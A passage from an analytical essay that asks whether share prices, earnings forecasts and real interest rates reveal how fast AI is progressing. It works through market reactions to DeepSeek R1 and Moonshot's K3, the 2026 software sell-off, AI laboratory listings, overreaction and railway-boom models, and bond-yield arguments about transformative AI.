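The news about R1 was its cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, its comparable model. DeepSeek also said that training the underlying base model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Stanford's AI Index had estimated that OpenAI's older GPT-4 cost $79 million to train. Analysts later doubted DeepSeek's figures, but investors had to decide at once what the figures would mean if true. If a strong model needed so little computing, technology companies might buy far fewer chips than expected, and Nvidia's future profits would shrink.

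Moonshot made no such claim for K3. It charged $15 per million tokens of output, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to answer. Running a standard set of tests with K3 cost 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly four times as much as with Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model. Customers had gained another supplier of near-frontier AI at roughly the going price, so investors had little reason to cut their estimates of chip demand.

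That was bad news for companies selling the same thing. Until K3 appeared, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model on one widely used index, and MiniMax had the only open model that could take in both images and video. Alibaba and Tencent also train good open-weight models, but their shares fell by only about 1%. Taboga attributes the difference to these conglomerates' cloud services, customer relationships and other businesses, which let them make money from AI even when somebody else's model is better. In the notation above, K3 probably raised B and sharply cut Zhipu's k.

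The evidence is weaker than the contrast in the table suggests, and Taboga warns against treating the returns as effects of the releases. Both windows were in earnings seasons. In July 2026 investors were also marking down chip makers in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. These events could also have moved prices, so the releases' true effects could be smaller or larger than the observed falls. Taboga chose the windows from market commentary, and they differ in length. The R1 window runs from Friday, January 24, 2025 to Monday, January 27, so it contains one day's trading, while the K3 window contains two. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so we can't know whether R1 would have lowered their share prices just as much.

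Most of these doubts do not undermine the difference in Nvidia's reaction. Its shares fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 around R1, but only 1.5 points more around K3. These figures are crude estimates of abnormal returns, but an earnings season is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Events after R1 suggest that Nvidia's fall was an especially poor guide to AI progress. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in a year, from $44 billion in February to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months of 2026. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens in the week R1 appeared and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026. OpenRouter's traffic to closed models from the four leading American laboratories grew nearly fortyfold over the same period, although their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Cheaper AI seems to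 have led people to use so much more of it that demand for chips rose.

Token counts exaggerate the growth in useful work because OpenRouter's own customer base grew and newer models use more tokens per task. The later revenue also doesn't prove that investors were foolish in January 2025, because the risk they were judging may have been real. But anyone who took the 17% fall as a sign that AI was slowing down would have been wrong about deployment, and also about capability, since R1 was an advance.

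### Where the gains went

If R1 moved profit away from chip makers, some of it should have gone to other companies. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, looked for it among companies that could use the model, measuring their exposure by how often managers had mentioned generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. More than half the companies had never mentioned it, so the "high-exposure" group consists of all those that had. Over the six trading days from January 21 to January 28, the 733 high-exposure companies earned abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage points higher than the rest. AI developers and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao examined separately, lost 4.6%.

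Several details suggest that investors were pricing in cheaper AI. The gain was larger for companies that were short of money, and for companies with secrets to protect, which could now run a strong model on their own machines. The gain didn't reverse over the following month. The effect disappeared when Zhao sorted companies by mentions of tariffs instead, or shifted the window to the days before the release. Analysts also raised their forecasts for the high-exposure companies relative to the others.

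The study is a preliminary draft, and counting words on earnings calls is a rough way to find companies that would benefit. Its estimate of the total gain, about $200 billion, is a third of the roughly $600 billion that Nvidia lost on January 27. R1 may still have done more good than harm, because employees, students, private companies and ordinary customers also gained from a free model, and share prices don't measure those gains.

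### The 2026 fall in software shares

In the second large case, AI seemed to threaten companies' existing business, so O matters rather than k. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), which serves the world's central banks, found that software shares fell almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026. The worst losses came early in the new year. On January 12 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, meaning a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The S&P index of software and services companies had lost 25% by February 23, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*, and the low came in April.

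Traders named the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the business of renting out programs over the internet. They feared that companies would use AI to do the work of rented programs or to write their own. On January 30 Anthropic had released a set of plug-ins that adapted Cowork for legal work, sales, marketing and data analysis. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reported a sixth straight day of losses on February 4, with about $830 billion in market value lost. Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* points out that the trigger was small, just eleven sets of freely licensed files for a trial version that ran only on Apple computers. Investors were reacting more to where they thought the technology was heading than to the product.

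Investors had reasons besides fear of AI to sell software shares. According to BIS, they were moving out of expensive American technology shares in general and worrying about how much the largest companies were spending on data centres. But software did badly compared with other sectors, so fear of AI probably explains a good part of its fall.

MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, found in *Markets in Focus* (2026), however, that forecasts of short-term earnings growth for American software companies rose throughout February. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reported that by October analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow 20.6% in 2026, up from 13.8% at the end of March. The difference probably came from expectations for later years. Arrieta (2026), in *A Bug in the Software*, noted that analysts had begun to lower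 their estimates of longer-term growth even while the near-term outlook held or improved. Near-term earnings can hold up because a customer with a three-year contract, for example, keeps paying until it ends, even if the customer doesn't plan to renew.

Investors were selling the companies that build data centres, for fear that AI spending would earn too little, and software companies, for fear that AI would destroy them. Both fears can be right if the benefit goes to customers, although Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, thought that investors were contradicting themselves, and Dubach comments that "Both cannot be true." Suppose AI lets any competent firm write its own accounting program, and competition between AI laboratories keeps the price of doing so low. Software companies then lose sales, AI companies earn little, and the firms that need accounting programs save a great deal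 of money. Nordhaus's average would lead one to expect roughly this result.

Software shares recovered as abruptly as they had fallen. On August 27 shares of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, rose 23%. They had been down as much as 43% for the year and ended the day down only about 4%, according to Bao (2026), in *Salesforce jumps 23%, setting off a SaaS rebound*. The results that prompted the rise were unremarkable. Revenue had grown 11%, more slowly than in the previous quarter, or 6.4% without an acquisition, though Salesforce predicted that growth would speed up slightly. By October 6 the software index was up 5% for the year.

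Not every company recovered. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, fell 9% one day in June although it had beaten forecasts and raised its guidance (Moadel, 2026, *Adobe Tumbles 9% on CFO Exit, Downgrades*). The departure of its finance chief and analyst downgrades make that drop hard to interpret, but by early December Adobe was still down more than a third for the year (Thoelcke, 2026, *Adobe Stopped Selling Boxed Software and the Stock Dipped*). Salesforce fell again after its December 2 report, which paired strong results with weak guidance (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

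Between February and October, investors changed their minds about how much of the software companies' profit AI agents would take, and how soon, even though the agents had not got worse. They may change their minds again. One strategist told Reuters that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be running. Good earnings in 2026 therefore don't settle whether the sell-off was a mistake. The software index was a poor measure of AI progress because it fell on news of more capable AI and recovered when investors were reassured about old business models.

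### Can comparing companies recover the signal?

Defenders of market signals can reasonably reply that investors should compare companies instead of looking at indexes. Investors could distinguish R1 from K3 by the returns of Nvidia and Zhipu, but not by the S&P 500. BIS found that the movements of individual shares had grown far more than those of the index, so an index could hide large differences between companies. There is also evidence that these differences are related to AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts American companies by "AI beta", a measure of how their shares had moved with AI in the previous 13 weeks. Around major model releases, the shares of companies with a high AI beta outperformed those of companies with a low one.

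This reply is partly right, because a few dozen share prices are often enough to tell what kind of news investors think they have heard. If shares in chip makers fall and shares in companies that use AI rise, the news is probably about cost. If shares in rival laboratories fall and those in chip makers hold steady, it is probably about competition.

Inferring the amount of progress from there is much harder. Take two companies with no business except AI. The ratio of their values is k₁B/k₂B = k₁/k₂, so B drops out. As with the shuttle contractors, the comparison removes the effects of interest rates and overall market sentiment, but it also removes total progress. Zhipu's fall against MiniMax shows how investors expect the two to divide a benefit, but not how large they expect it to be. Comparing AI companies with companies that AI barely affects keeps B, but mixes it with changes in k.

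Investors also don't always distinguish between companies. MSCI found that almost all of the software sector's drag on American returns in early 2026 came from the industry as a whole rather than from differences between companies within it, so comparing Adobe with Salesforce at that stage would have revealed little. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of financial technology, found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Eight vendors of older systems had an average abnormal return of −6.4% over three days around February 24, but trading in the control group of software and infrastructure companies rose almost as much as trading in the vendors' shares.

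Even when investors do distinguish, they can get the direction wrong. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike fell 10% in one day of the sell-off, according to PE Insights' *Software reset prompts recalibration across private equity portfolios*. By October its shares had more than doubled since the start of the year, because companies were spending heavily to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) said sentiment about such companies had shifted from "threatened" by AI to a "critical requirement" for adopting it. Investors saw better AI as bad for CrowdStrike in February and good for it by autumn, so using its share price as a signal of progress at either time would have required knowing which view they held.

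Comparisons across companies are therefore most useful for learning which ones investors expect a new model to help or hurt, once tests have shown that the model is capable, but they are a poor substitute for those tests.

### What changes when laboratories list their shares

For most of the AI boom, the leading laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were private. DeepSeek and Moonshot were also private when they released the models that moved other companies' shares. Share prices showed how DeepSeek's R1 affected Nvidia and how Moonshot's K3 affected Zhipu, but not how much either release benefited its maker. Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot had so many customers that it had to pause new subscriptions, and it was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

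Share prices reflected the value of Anthropic and OpenAI only indirectly. Amazon owned stakes in both laboratories, Alphabet in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, but each stake was a small part of a huge company. In July 2026 traders could also bet on the two laboratories through futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Around the release of K3, the Anthropic futures fell 1.8% and the OpenAI futures fell 5.0%. Taboga warns that few people traded these contracts, so their prices may contain little information.

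The gap is now closing as AI developers go public. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and its shares began trading on November 19. A listed laboratory must publish regular accounts, and thousands of investors now have a reason to study its models. News of a better Claude can now raise Anthropic's own share price, whereas before it could only affect the shares of Anthropic's suppliers, its part-owners and the companies whose business Claude harms.

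A laboratory's share price still depends on the profit that laboratory can capture. Zhipu's shares lost a third of their value in two days because a rival's model was good. A basket of every laboratory's shares would cancel some of this effect, since one laboratory may gain what another loses, but in July Moonshot had no listed shares to include. The basket can also fall while AI improves and people use more of it, if competition drives down what all the laboratories can charge.

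New listings are also hard to value. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows. The shares lost 13% between the open and the close, though nobody's view of Claude probably changed that much in those few hours.

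A listing can mislead people who follow the whole market, too. Anthropic's listing added well over a trillion dollars to the total value of American shares in a day, although its models were no more capable than the day before. Revell (2026) explains in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds will buy the shares over time. The indexes will then include both Anthropic and many of the companies it threatens. If Hobijn and Jovanovic are right about the 1970s and 1980s, the market falls when a technology first threatens old companies and rises when the technology's winners go public. On a chart, that rise would look like a burst of progress, even though the progress had happened years earlier.

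## The case that investors and analysts overshoot

Investors can be right that AI is advancing and still pay too much for AI shares. According to the overreaction view, investors and analysts respond to real good news but expect too much profit from it, so prices climb too far and fall back when earnings disappoint. Supporters look mainly at analysts' long-term growth forecasts, which are estimates of a company's annual earnings growth over about three to five years.

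In the week of May 5, 2026, the long-term earnings growth forecast for the S&P 500 reached 20.2% a year, above the dot-com peak of 18.6% in 2000. In *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*, Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, treats this as a warning and argues that times of high predicted growth have typically been bad times to buy shares.

### From good news to excess optimism

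*Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) attributes the error to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar type. Most giant companies once grew very fast, so a fast-growing company reminds investors of giants, and they give too little weight to the many fast growers that ended up ordinary.

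A later paper by the same economists applies the idea to the whole market. In Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, a growth forecast equals the best forecast that the available information allows, plus some excess optimism, e. In simplified form, the excess changes each year like this:

e(this year) = ρ × e(last year) + θ × news

Here "news" is the amount by which the year's information should have changed the forecast. That information can include things that have not yet affected earnings, such as a new technology. People react correctly if θ is zero and overreact if it is above zero. The fraction of last year's excess that remains is ρ.

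Suppose everyone correctly expects growth of 10%, and then good news justifies 12%. If θ is 0.5, people raise their forecast by 3 points instead of 2, to 13%. If ρ is 0.6 and no more news arrives, the excess shrinks from 1 point to 0.6 after a year and 0.36 after two. The forecast falls and shareholders earn less than they expected, even without bad news.

### Testing for overreaction

Bordalo and colleagues tested the model on S&P 500 companies from the early 1980s to 2015. For each month they took the median long-term forecast for every company and averaged these, giving more weight to companies with a higher market value. They then estimated

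G − F = b₀ + b₁ × ΔF + b₂ × F₋₁ + error

where F is the average forecast, G is the yearly earnings growth over the following five years, ΔF is the change in the forecast over the past year, and F₋₁ is the forecast a year earlier. If analysts overreact, b₁ should be negative, because growth will fall short after they have raised their forecasts. If they react too little, it should be positive. The estimate was −0.84, more than five times its standard error.

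The same two variables predicted share returns. The return over the next five years was about 12% lower when the past year's revision was one standard deviation higher, and about 16% lower when the earlier forecast was one standard deviation higher. The long-term forecast by itself explained 25% of the variation in five-year returns, while the forecast for the coming year explained only 3%.

One objection is that analysts may pick whatever growth rate justifies the current share price. The ratio of share prices to dividends explained 48% of the variation in five-year returns by itself, and adding analysts' long-term forecast raised this only to 52%, so the forecast was of little extra use for predicting returns. But the forecasts help to explain why high prices have preceded low returns. After Bordalo and colleagues removed the part of returns associated with later forecast revisions and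 errors, the price-dividend ratio lost about four-fifths of its predictive effect over five years. That fits the theory that high prices contain excess optimism.

The sample is also small. Thirty-four years contain about seven separate five-year periods, and the dot-com boom and the 2008 crisis dominate them. The results for individual companies are somewhat reassuring, because the pattern held without the years 1998–2002 and 2007–2009. But forecasts and revisions explained only about 1% of the variation in individual companies' returns, so overreaction is very little help in predicting how any one share will do.

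It is more informative about fashionable groups of shares. On average, the tenth of companies with the lowest long-term forecasts returned 5.5% a year more than the tenth with the highest. When the forecast for the whole market had been 15.5%, two standard deviations above its average of 12.2%, the gap widened to an estimated 23.5% a year. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the companies with the highest forecasts often belong to the "hot" sector. In 2026 that is AI, especially chips. Yardeni (2026), in *Irrational Exuberance In S&P 500 FEMO?*, found that much of the optimism about earnings was concentrated in technology companies, particularly chip makers, where the AI boom has raised margins and pricing power.

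### How rarely fast growth lasts

Few companies have ever grown as fast as analysts now expect the whole index to grow. Between 1951 and 1998, only about one American company in ten grew by more than 18% a year for ten years. Among the largest companies, the top tenth grew by about 16% a year or more. These figures overstate growth because they count reinvested dividends and leave out companies that did not survive the ten years.

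Past growth also did little to predict which companies would grow quickly. Over a typical five-year period, 3.0% of surviving companies beat the median company's earnings growth every year, compared with the 3.1% expected if each year were a coin toss. Among technology and drug companies, 4.1% did so, which was about four more companies than expected by chance.

Sales growth was more persistent than profit growth. About 6.3% of companies beat the median in sales growth five years running, twice as many as chance would produce. A company can keep winning customers while competition and rising costs reduce its profit. AI deployment, which usually raises sales, could therefore keep growing for years after profit growth has faded.

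Analysts did a poor job of predicting which companies' earnings would grow. These are the medians for companies ranked by long-term forecast between 1982 and 1998:

| Group | Forecast growth a year | Actual growth a year over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest fifth of forecasts | 22.4% | 9.5% |
| Lowest fifth of forecasts | 6.0% | 2.0% |

Analysts ranked companies' growth in the right order, but dividend yields, a much simpler measure, predicted long-term growth about as well as their forecasts did. Companies that pay out large dividends tend to grow more slowly.

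Analysts' incentives could also explain these errors. Brokers earn commissions when clients trade and fees when companies hire them, so their analysts have reasons to publish optimistic forecasts. Around the end of the 1990s, long-term forecasts of earnings growth averaged about 18% for American companies but 11% for foreign companies of similar size. Incentives can explain why forecasts are usually too high, but they don't easily explain why forecasts are most excessive just after analysts have raised them, a pattern that overreaction predicts.

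### What growth of 20.2% would require

Lamont reports that since 1985 analysts have on average predicted earnings growth of 13% a year, while S&P 500 companies have achieved about 7%. The 13% figure is plausible, since forecasts in Bordalo and colleagues' data averaged 12.2% over a shorter period. But the comparison may exaggerate the error, because the average forecast gives more weight to companies with a high market value, which often have small profits and high expected growth.

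Take two companies worth $100 each. One earns $2, which analysts expect to grow 30% a year, and the other earns $8, which they expect to grow 5%. The average forecast weighted by market value is 17.5%, but if both forecasts come true, total profits will grow by only 12% a year over five years. Weighting is probably not the main cause of the gap, however, because the gap is nearly as large for individual companies. Between 1982 and 1998, their median forecast was about 14.5% and their median outcome was about 9%. A newer problem is that few analysts still publish long-term forecasts, so a handful of people may have a large influence on the 20.2%.

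Small differences in yearly growth add up over five years:

| Growth a year | Profit in year five, for each $100 today |
| --- | --- |
| 20.2%, the forecast of May 2026 | $251 |
| 14.2%, the forecast minus the usual excess of 6 points | $194 |
| 7%, the average outcome since 1985 | $140 |

If growth returns to 7%, profits in year five will be 44% lower than the forecast implies, but Lamont's averages alone don't justify expecting 7%. If analysts are too optimistic by their usual margin, profits will still almost double. The overreaction results suggest the error will be larger than usual, because the forecast is unusually high and rose quickly.

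The regression's estimate for a growth forecast of 20.2% deserves little trust. It implies that shareholders would lose more than a fifth of their money over five years, but the forecast is nearly five standard deviations above the average and higher than any in the sample. The 2026 figure may also come from a differently constructed index.

Lamont also gives two reasons for doubt. In 2016 he thought Tesla was absurdly overvalued, but over the next five years the company grew fast enough to prove him wrong. South Korean shares tripled in the year before he wrote, yet their forward P/E fell because earnings forecasts rose even faster. Analysts may have raised those forecasts because of good news about Korean technology companies, or to catch up with the share prices.

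The American market raises a similar problem for the theory. Bordalo and colleagues use analysts' forecasts to measure what investors believe, but in 2026 the beliefs of the two groups seem to have diverged. Investors who believed in 20% growth would normally pay more for each dollar of next year's forecast profit, but the forward P/E of the S&P 500 fell while analysts were raising their forecasts. Analysts may be overshooting, and investors may already be discounting their forecasts.

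### A boom and bust without mistakes

Share prices can boom and crash without anyone overreacting. In 2009 the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi published a model in which shares in new-technology companies soar and then collapse even though investors use all their information correctly.

The model starts with a large old economy and a few small companies that use a new technology. Nobody knows how productive the technology will be, and investors learn by watching those companies. At this stage, uncertainty makes the shares worth more because growth compounds. An even chance of 0% or 20% annual growth for ten years multiplies profit by 3.6 on average, while a certain 10% multiplies it by 2.6. Investors ask for little extra return for the risk because these companies make up a tiny part of their wealth.

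Good results from the small companies then raise expected profits and make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. After adoption, everyone's income depends on how productive the technology turns out to be, so investors can no longer spread the risk by owning other assets. They therefore require a higher return, which lowers share prices.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, set out the two extreme cases. Let σ be the uncertainty about the technology's productivity, γ investors' dislike of risk, and A a number that grows with the time left for gains to build up. Uncertainty then changes the logarithm of the share price by

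½A²σ² if the economy never adopts the technology, and

½(1 − 2γ)A²σ² if it adopts the technology at once.

With γ at 4, the model's standard value, the second expression is −3.5A²σ², so uncertainty now lowers the price by seven times as much as it used to raise it. Early in the process, the effect of higher profits is stronger. Close to adoption, the effect of higher required returns can become stronger, in which case shares crash because the technology is succeeding.

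Investors in the model can't predict the crash. At the start they give the technology only about a 2% chance of economy-wide adoption. Across all the simulated histories, including the many failures, shares earn on average the return investors required. The boom and bust appear only when someone looks back at the technologies that succeeded.

### Railway shares in the 1850s

Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with American railways before the Civil War. In the 1830s and 1840s it was far from clear that railways would be widely adopted, because moving goods by water was much cheaper. The network then grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860, and the first railway bridge across the Mississippi opened in 1856. Pástor and Veronesi date economy-wide adoption to around 1857.

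Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58% and other shares by 34%. The model predicts this pattern of a sharp fall for the new technology and a milder one for everything else. It also predicts that the new technology's risk will spread through the economy. For each 1% move in other shares, railway shares moved by about 0.2% in 1850 and about 1.8% in 1856.

The data are sparse. Before 1848 no month has usable returns for more than five railway shares, and each estimate of how closely railway shares moved with other shares uses only 36 monthly returns. The crash also has other possible explanations. Grain prices fell, a large shipment of gold sank at sea, and banks failed in the autumn of 1857, although share prices had begun to fall months before the banking panic. Railway companies laid less track after 1856, so investors may have expected lower profits. The choice of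 1857 as the year of adoption also rests partly on the price movements that the model is supposed to explain.

American railway shares lost more than half their value in a decade when the network more than tripled. Someone who used those shares to judge whether railways were spreading would have been wrong.

### Does the rational explanation fit AI?

The crash in the model depends heavily on a simplification. In the main version, the economy decides only once, on a fixed date, whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely decision from "never" to "now", so the required return jumps. When Gutierrez and Ready let the economy adopt at whatever time was best, risk built up gradually and the share price rose until adoption. They found no crash in any of the 16 combinations of settings they tried, though they could produce one with other settings,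 which they consider implausible.

Pástor and Veronesi had also tried flexible timing and reported similar results. But they plotted the share price divided by book value, the accounting value of the company's capital. That ratio can fall while the price rises if book value grows faster.

Gutierrez and Ready also looked for share prices falling while profitability still improved, a pattern that would distinguish this explanation from others. They did not find it in the dot-com crash, when profitability and prices fell together, or among AI companies between October 2022 and December 2025, when both rose.

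The autumn of 2026 seems to fit the model better, since Nvidia's shares plunged while its revenue was still growing fast. But the drop had other possible causes, including the questions about Nvidia's accounting. To support the rational explanation, researchers would have to show that AI shares had started to move more closely with the rest of the economy, as railway shares did in the 1850s.

### If AI raises growth itself

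The 7% average comes from decades in which AI had little effect on the economy, so optimists can argue that it no longer applies. Yardeni (2026), in *2028 Should Be A Good Year*, stands by a prediction from August 2020 that new technologies would bring another Roaring Twenties. Higher productivity would speed up economic growth, raise real wages, widen profit margins and increase earnings. Yardeni points out that productivity growth has increased since the decade began.

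Earnings growth has averaged only about 7% since 1985, even though those years brought the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. AI would have to raise profits much more than those technologies did, and the historical record can't rule that out.

Faster economic growth would not be enough by itself. If the economy grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, it will be 1.28 times as large after five years. Earnings that grow 20.2% a year will be 2.51 times as large, so these companies' profits would nearly double relative to the economy. If AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, their profits would still have to rise by more than half relative to the economy. Companies can earn part of that increase abroad, but most of it would have to come from keeping more of the value AI produces. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the benefit is a reason to doubt that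 they will. The forecast would be easy to meet only if the economy grew much faster than 10% a year.

### What a disappointment would mean

Overreaction affects the size of a forecast more than its direction. In the model of Bordalo and colleagues, excess optimism is a multiple of real news, so when analysts raise their forecasts, something good has usually happened. The model leaves out forecasts that rise for no reason. Falling forecasts are harder to interpret because they may only reflect the end of earlier excess optimism. Investors can also become too pessimistic. In the 2008 crisis, long-term forecasts and share prices both fell sharply, and high returns followed.

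Earnings could fall short of analysts' forecasts even while AI systems improve, because competition could keep the systems' prices low. If S&P 500 earnings grow by 14% or 7% a year instead of the 20% that analysts expect, AI shares may well fall hard, and many people will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the technology has stalled. Economic benefits can also arrive after a crash. The three-year average of American productivity growth rose from 1% in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004, after dot-com shares had collapsed.

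## The case that markets underrate advanced AI

Some people think investors expect far too little from AI. High AI share prices don't rule this out, because Nvidia's price could be high even if investors expect AI to be just one more successful industry. Their best evidence comes from government bonds. If people expected AI to transform the economy within a few decades, they would save less today, and long-term real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would be much higher than they are.

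In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online essay, *AGI and the EMH*, whose title refers to artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis. They developed it into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which they revised in June 2026. They consider two extreme outcomes, one in which AI that people can control raises world economic growth above 30% a year and one in which AI that people can't control causes human extinction. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save for then. Borrowers would have to offer them more interest, so either expectation should raise real interest rates.

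### The formula

In the standard model of saving, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + p + γg − ½γ²s²

Here ρ is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting, p is the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and g is expected yearly growth in consumption per person. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, which economists call risk aversion because it also makes people dislike gambles. The last term depends on s, the standard deviation of growth, and lowers the rate because people save more when they are unsure about the future.

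Suppose impatience is 1%, there is no risk of catastrophe, γ is 1, and people expect growth of 2% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The real interest rate is then about 3%, because the uncertainty term subtracts only 0.02 percentage points. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to about 11%. If γ is 2, the same change in expected growth raises the rate from about 5% to about 21%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add another 2 percentage points in either case.

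The catastrophe term covers only disasters that leave no one to spend the savings. Fear of a depression, or of losing a job to AI, makes people save more, which lowers interest rates.

The growth term also depends on the assumption that people value an extra dollar less when they are richer. Chow and colleagues discuss two exceptions. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. And if AI creates new things worth buying, such as a treatment that adds decades to life, an extra dollar may stay just as valuable in a much richer world. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

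### Evidence from 89 countries

To test whether growth expectations move real rates, Chow and colleagues collected professional ten-year growth forecasts for 89 countries over about 30 years. They took real rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, or calculated them by subtracting forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They also subtracted an allowance for the risk of government default.

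In the 2023 version, real rates were 0.2 to 1 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth, with an average of 0.53. At that slope, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about 4 points to the real rate, half as much as in the example with γ at 1. But no country in the sample expected anything like an AI boom, so this extrapolates far beyond the data. Growth forecasts also explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in rates.

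Earlier studies found a weak or negative link between growth and real rates, but many used short-term rates, which central banks control. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that the 2026 version of the paper by Chow and colleagues again finds a positive link between real rates and both expected growth and the growth that followed.

The evidence on catastrophe is thinner. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In the 1980s, rich countries where people were more afraid of nuclear war tended to save less. The first two findings concern individuals, whose behaviour need not change interest rates for a whole economy, and the third is only a correlation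 across 19 countries.

### What current yields imply

The yield on ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds rose from about −1.1% in mid-2021 to 1.9% in April 2026, according to the asset manager State Street. It has probably risen since. Ordinary ten-year bonds yielded about 4.9% on November 20, 2026. In July, bond prices implied average inflation of about 2.2% over ten years, according to Axios' *The bond market's new bet on interest rates* (2026). If implied inflation was the same in November, the inflation-linked yield was about 2.7%, roughly a percentage point higher than at the end of 2022, just before Chow and colleagues published their essay.

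To see what a yield of 2.7% rules out, suppose growth will be 2% a year for five years, after which there is some chance that it jumps to 30% for the next five. Keeping impatience at 1% and γ at 1, the formula's logic gives these ten-year real rates:

| Chance of the jump | Average expected growth over ten years | Ten-year real rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
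| 20% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first as the chance of explosive growth increases, because a bond's value depends most on the futures in which people still need the money. A 10% chance adds less than a percentage point, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or inflation risk could hide, while a 50% chance adds almost five points and would be hard to miss.

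AI researchers' forecasts are closer to the lower rows of the table. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. With those odds, if such AI brought the growth jump five years from now, the ten-year real rate should be between 6% and 10%. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. A 20% chance of the jump would put the rate at 4.6%. Actual yields are lower than either forecast implies, but the gap for Erdil's is small enough that a different value for impatience could close it.

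These forecasts are about capability, though, whereas g in the formula is growth in consumption. AI might outperform every expert in 2028 and still not transform the economy until the late 2030s, because it takes time to build power stations and factories and to get legal permission. A low ten-year yield would then be consistent with even the AI Futures Project's forecast. The bond test therefore measures the economic effect that investors expect, and is weak evidence about capability unless one assumes that capability quickly produces growth.

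It is not clear that AI caused much of the recent rise in real yields either. Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* (2026) attributed it partly to the AI boom's demand for capital, but also to government deficits and fading worries about inflation. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimated that the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, rose by roughly a percentage point from its lows in 2020 and 2021. Only about a fifth of that rise came around news about government budgets, and none around major AI model releases. The method would miss expectations that spread gradually, but its results don't support the idea that bond investors are starting to price in AI.

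### Two conclusions from low rates

Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term interest rates that either transformative AI is probably decades away or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

People who draw the first conclusion trust investors for much the same reasons as defenders of market efficiency do. The US government bond market is one of the largest in the world, and its investors lose money when they are wrong. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were misjudging AI, a correction would be worth about $1 trillion in that market alone. *AGI and the EMH* appeared when long-term rates were lower than they are now. Later that year, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited the absence of high interest rates as part of its case that transformative AGI is not near. But bond yields can't justify a probability as low as 1%, since even a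 10% chance makes little difference to the yield.

Those who draw the second conclusion argue that bond investors have never experienced growth of 10% a year in a rich country, let alone 30%, and may never have asked what it would do to their portfolios. Researchers at AI laboratories see unreleased models and watch AI speed up their own work. On this view, their forecasts contain information that prices don't yet reflect. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin, who co-wrote the original essay, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

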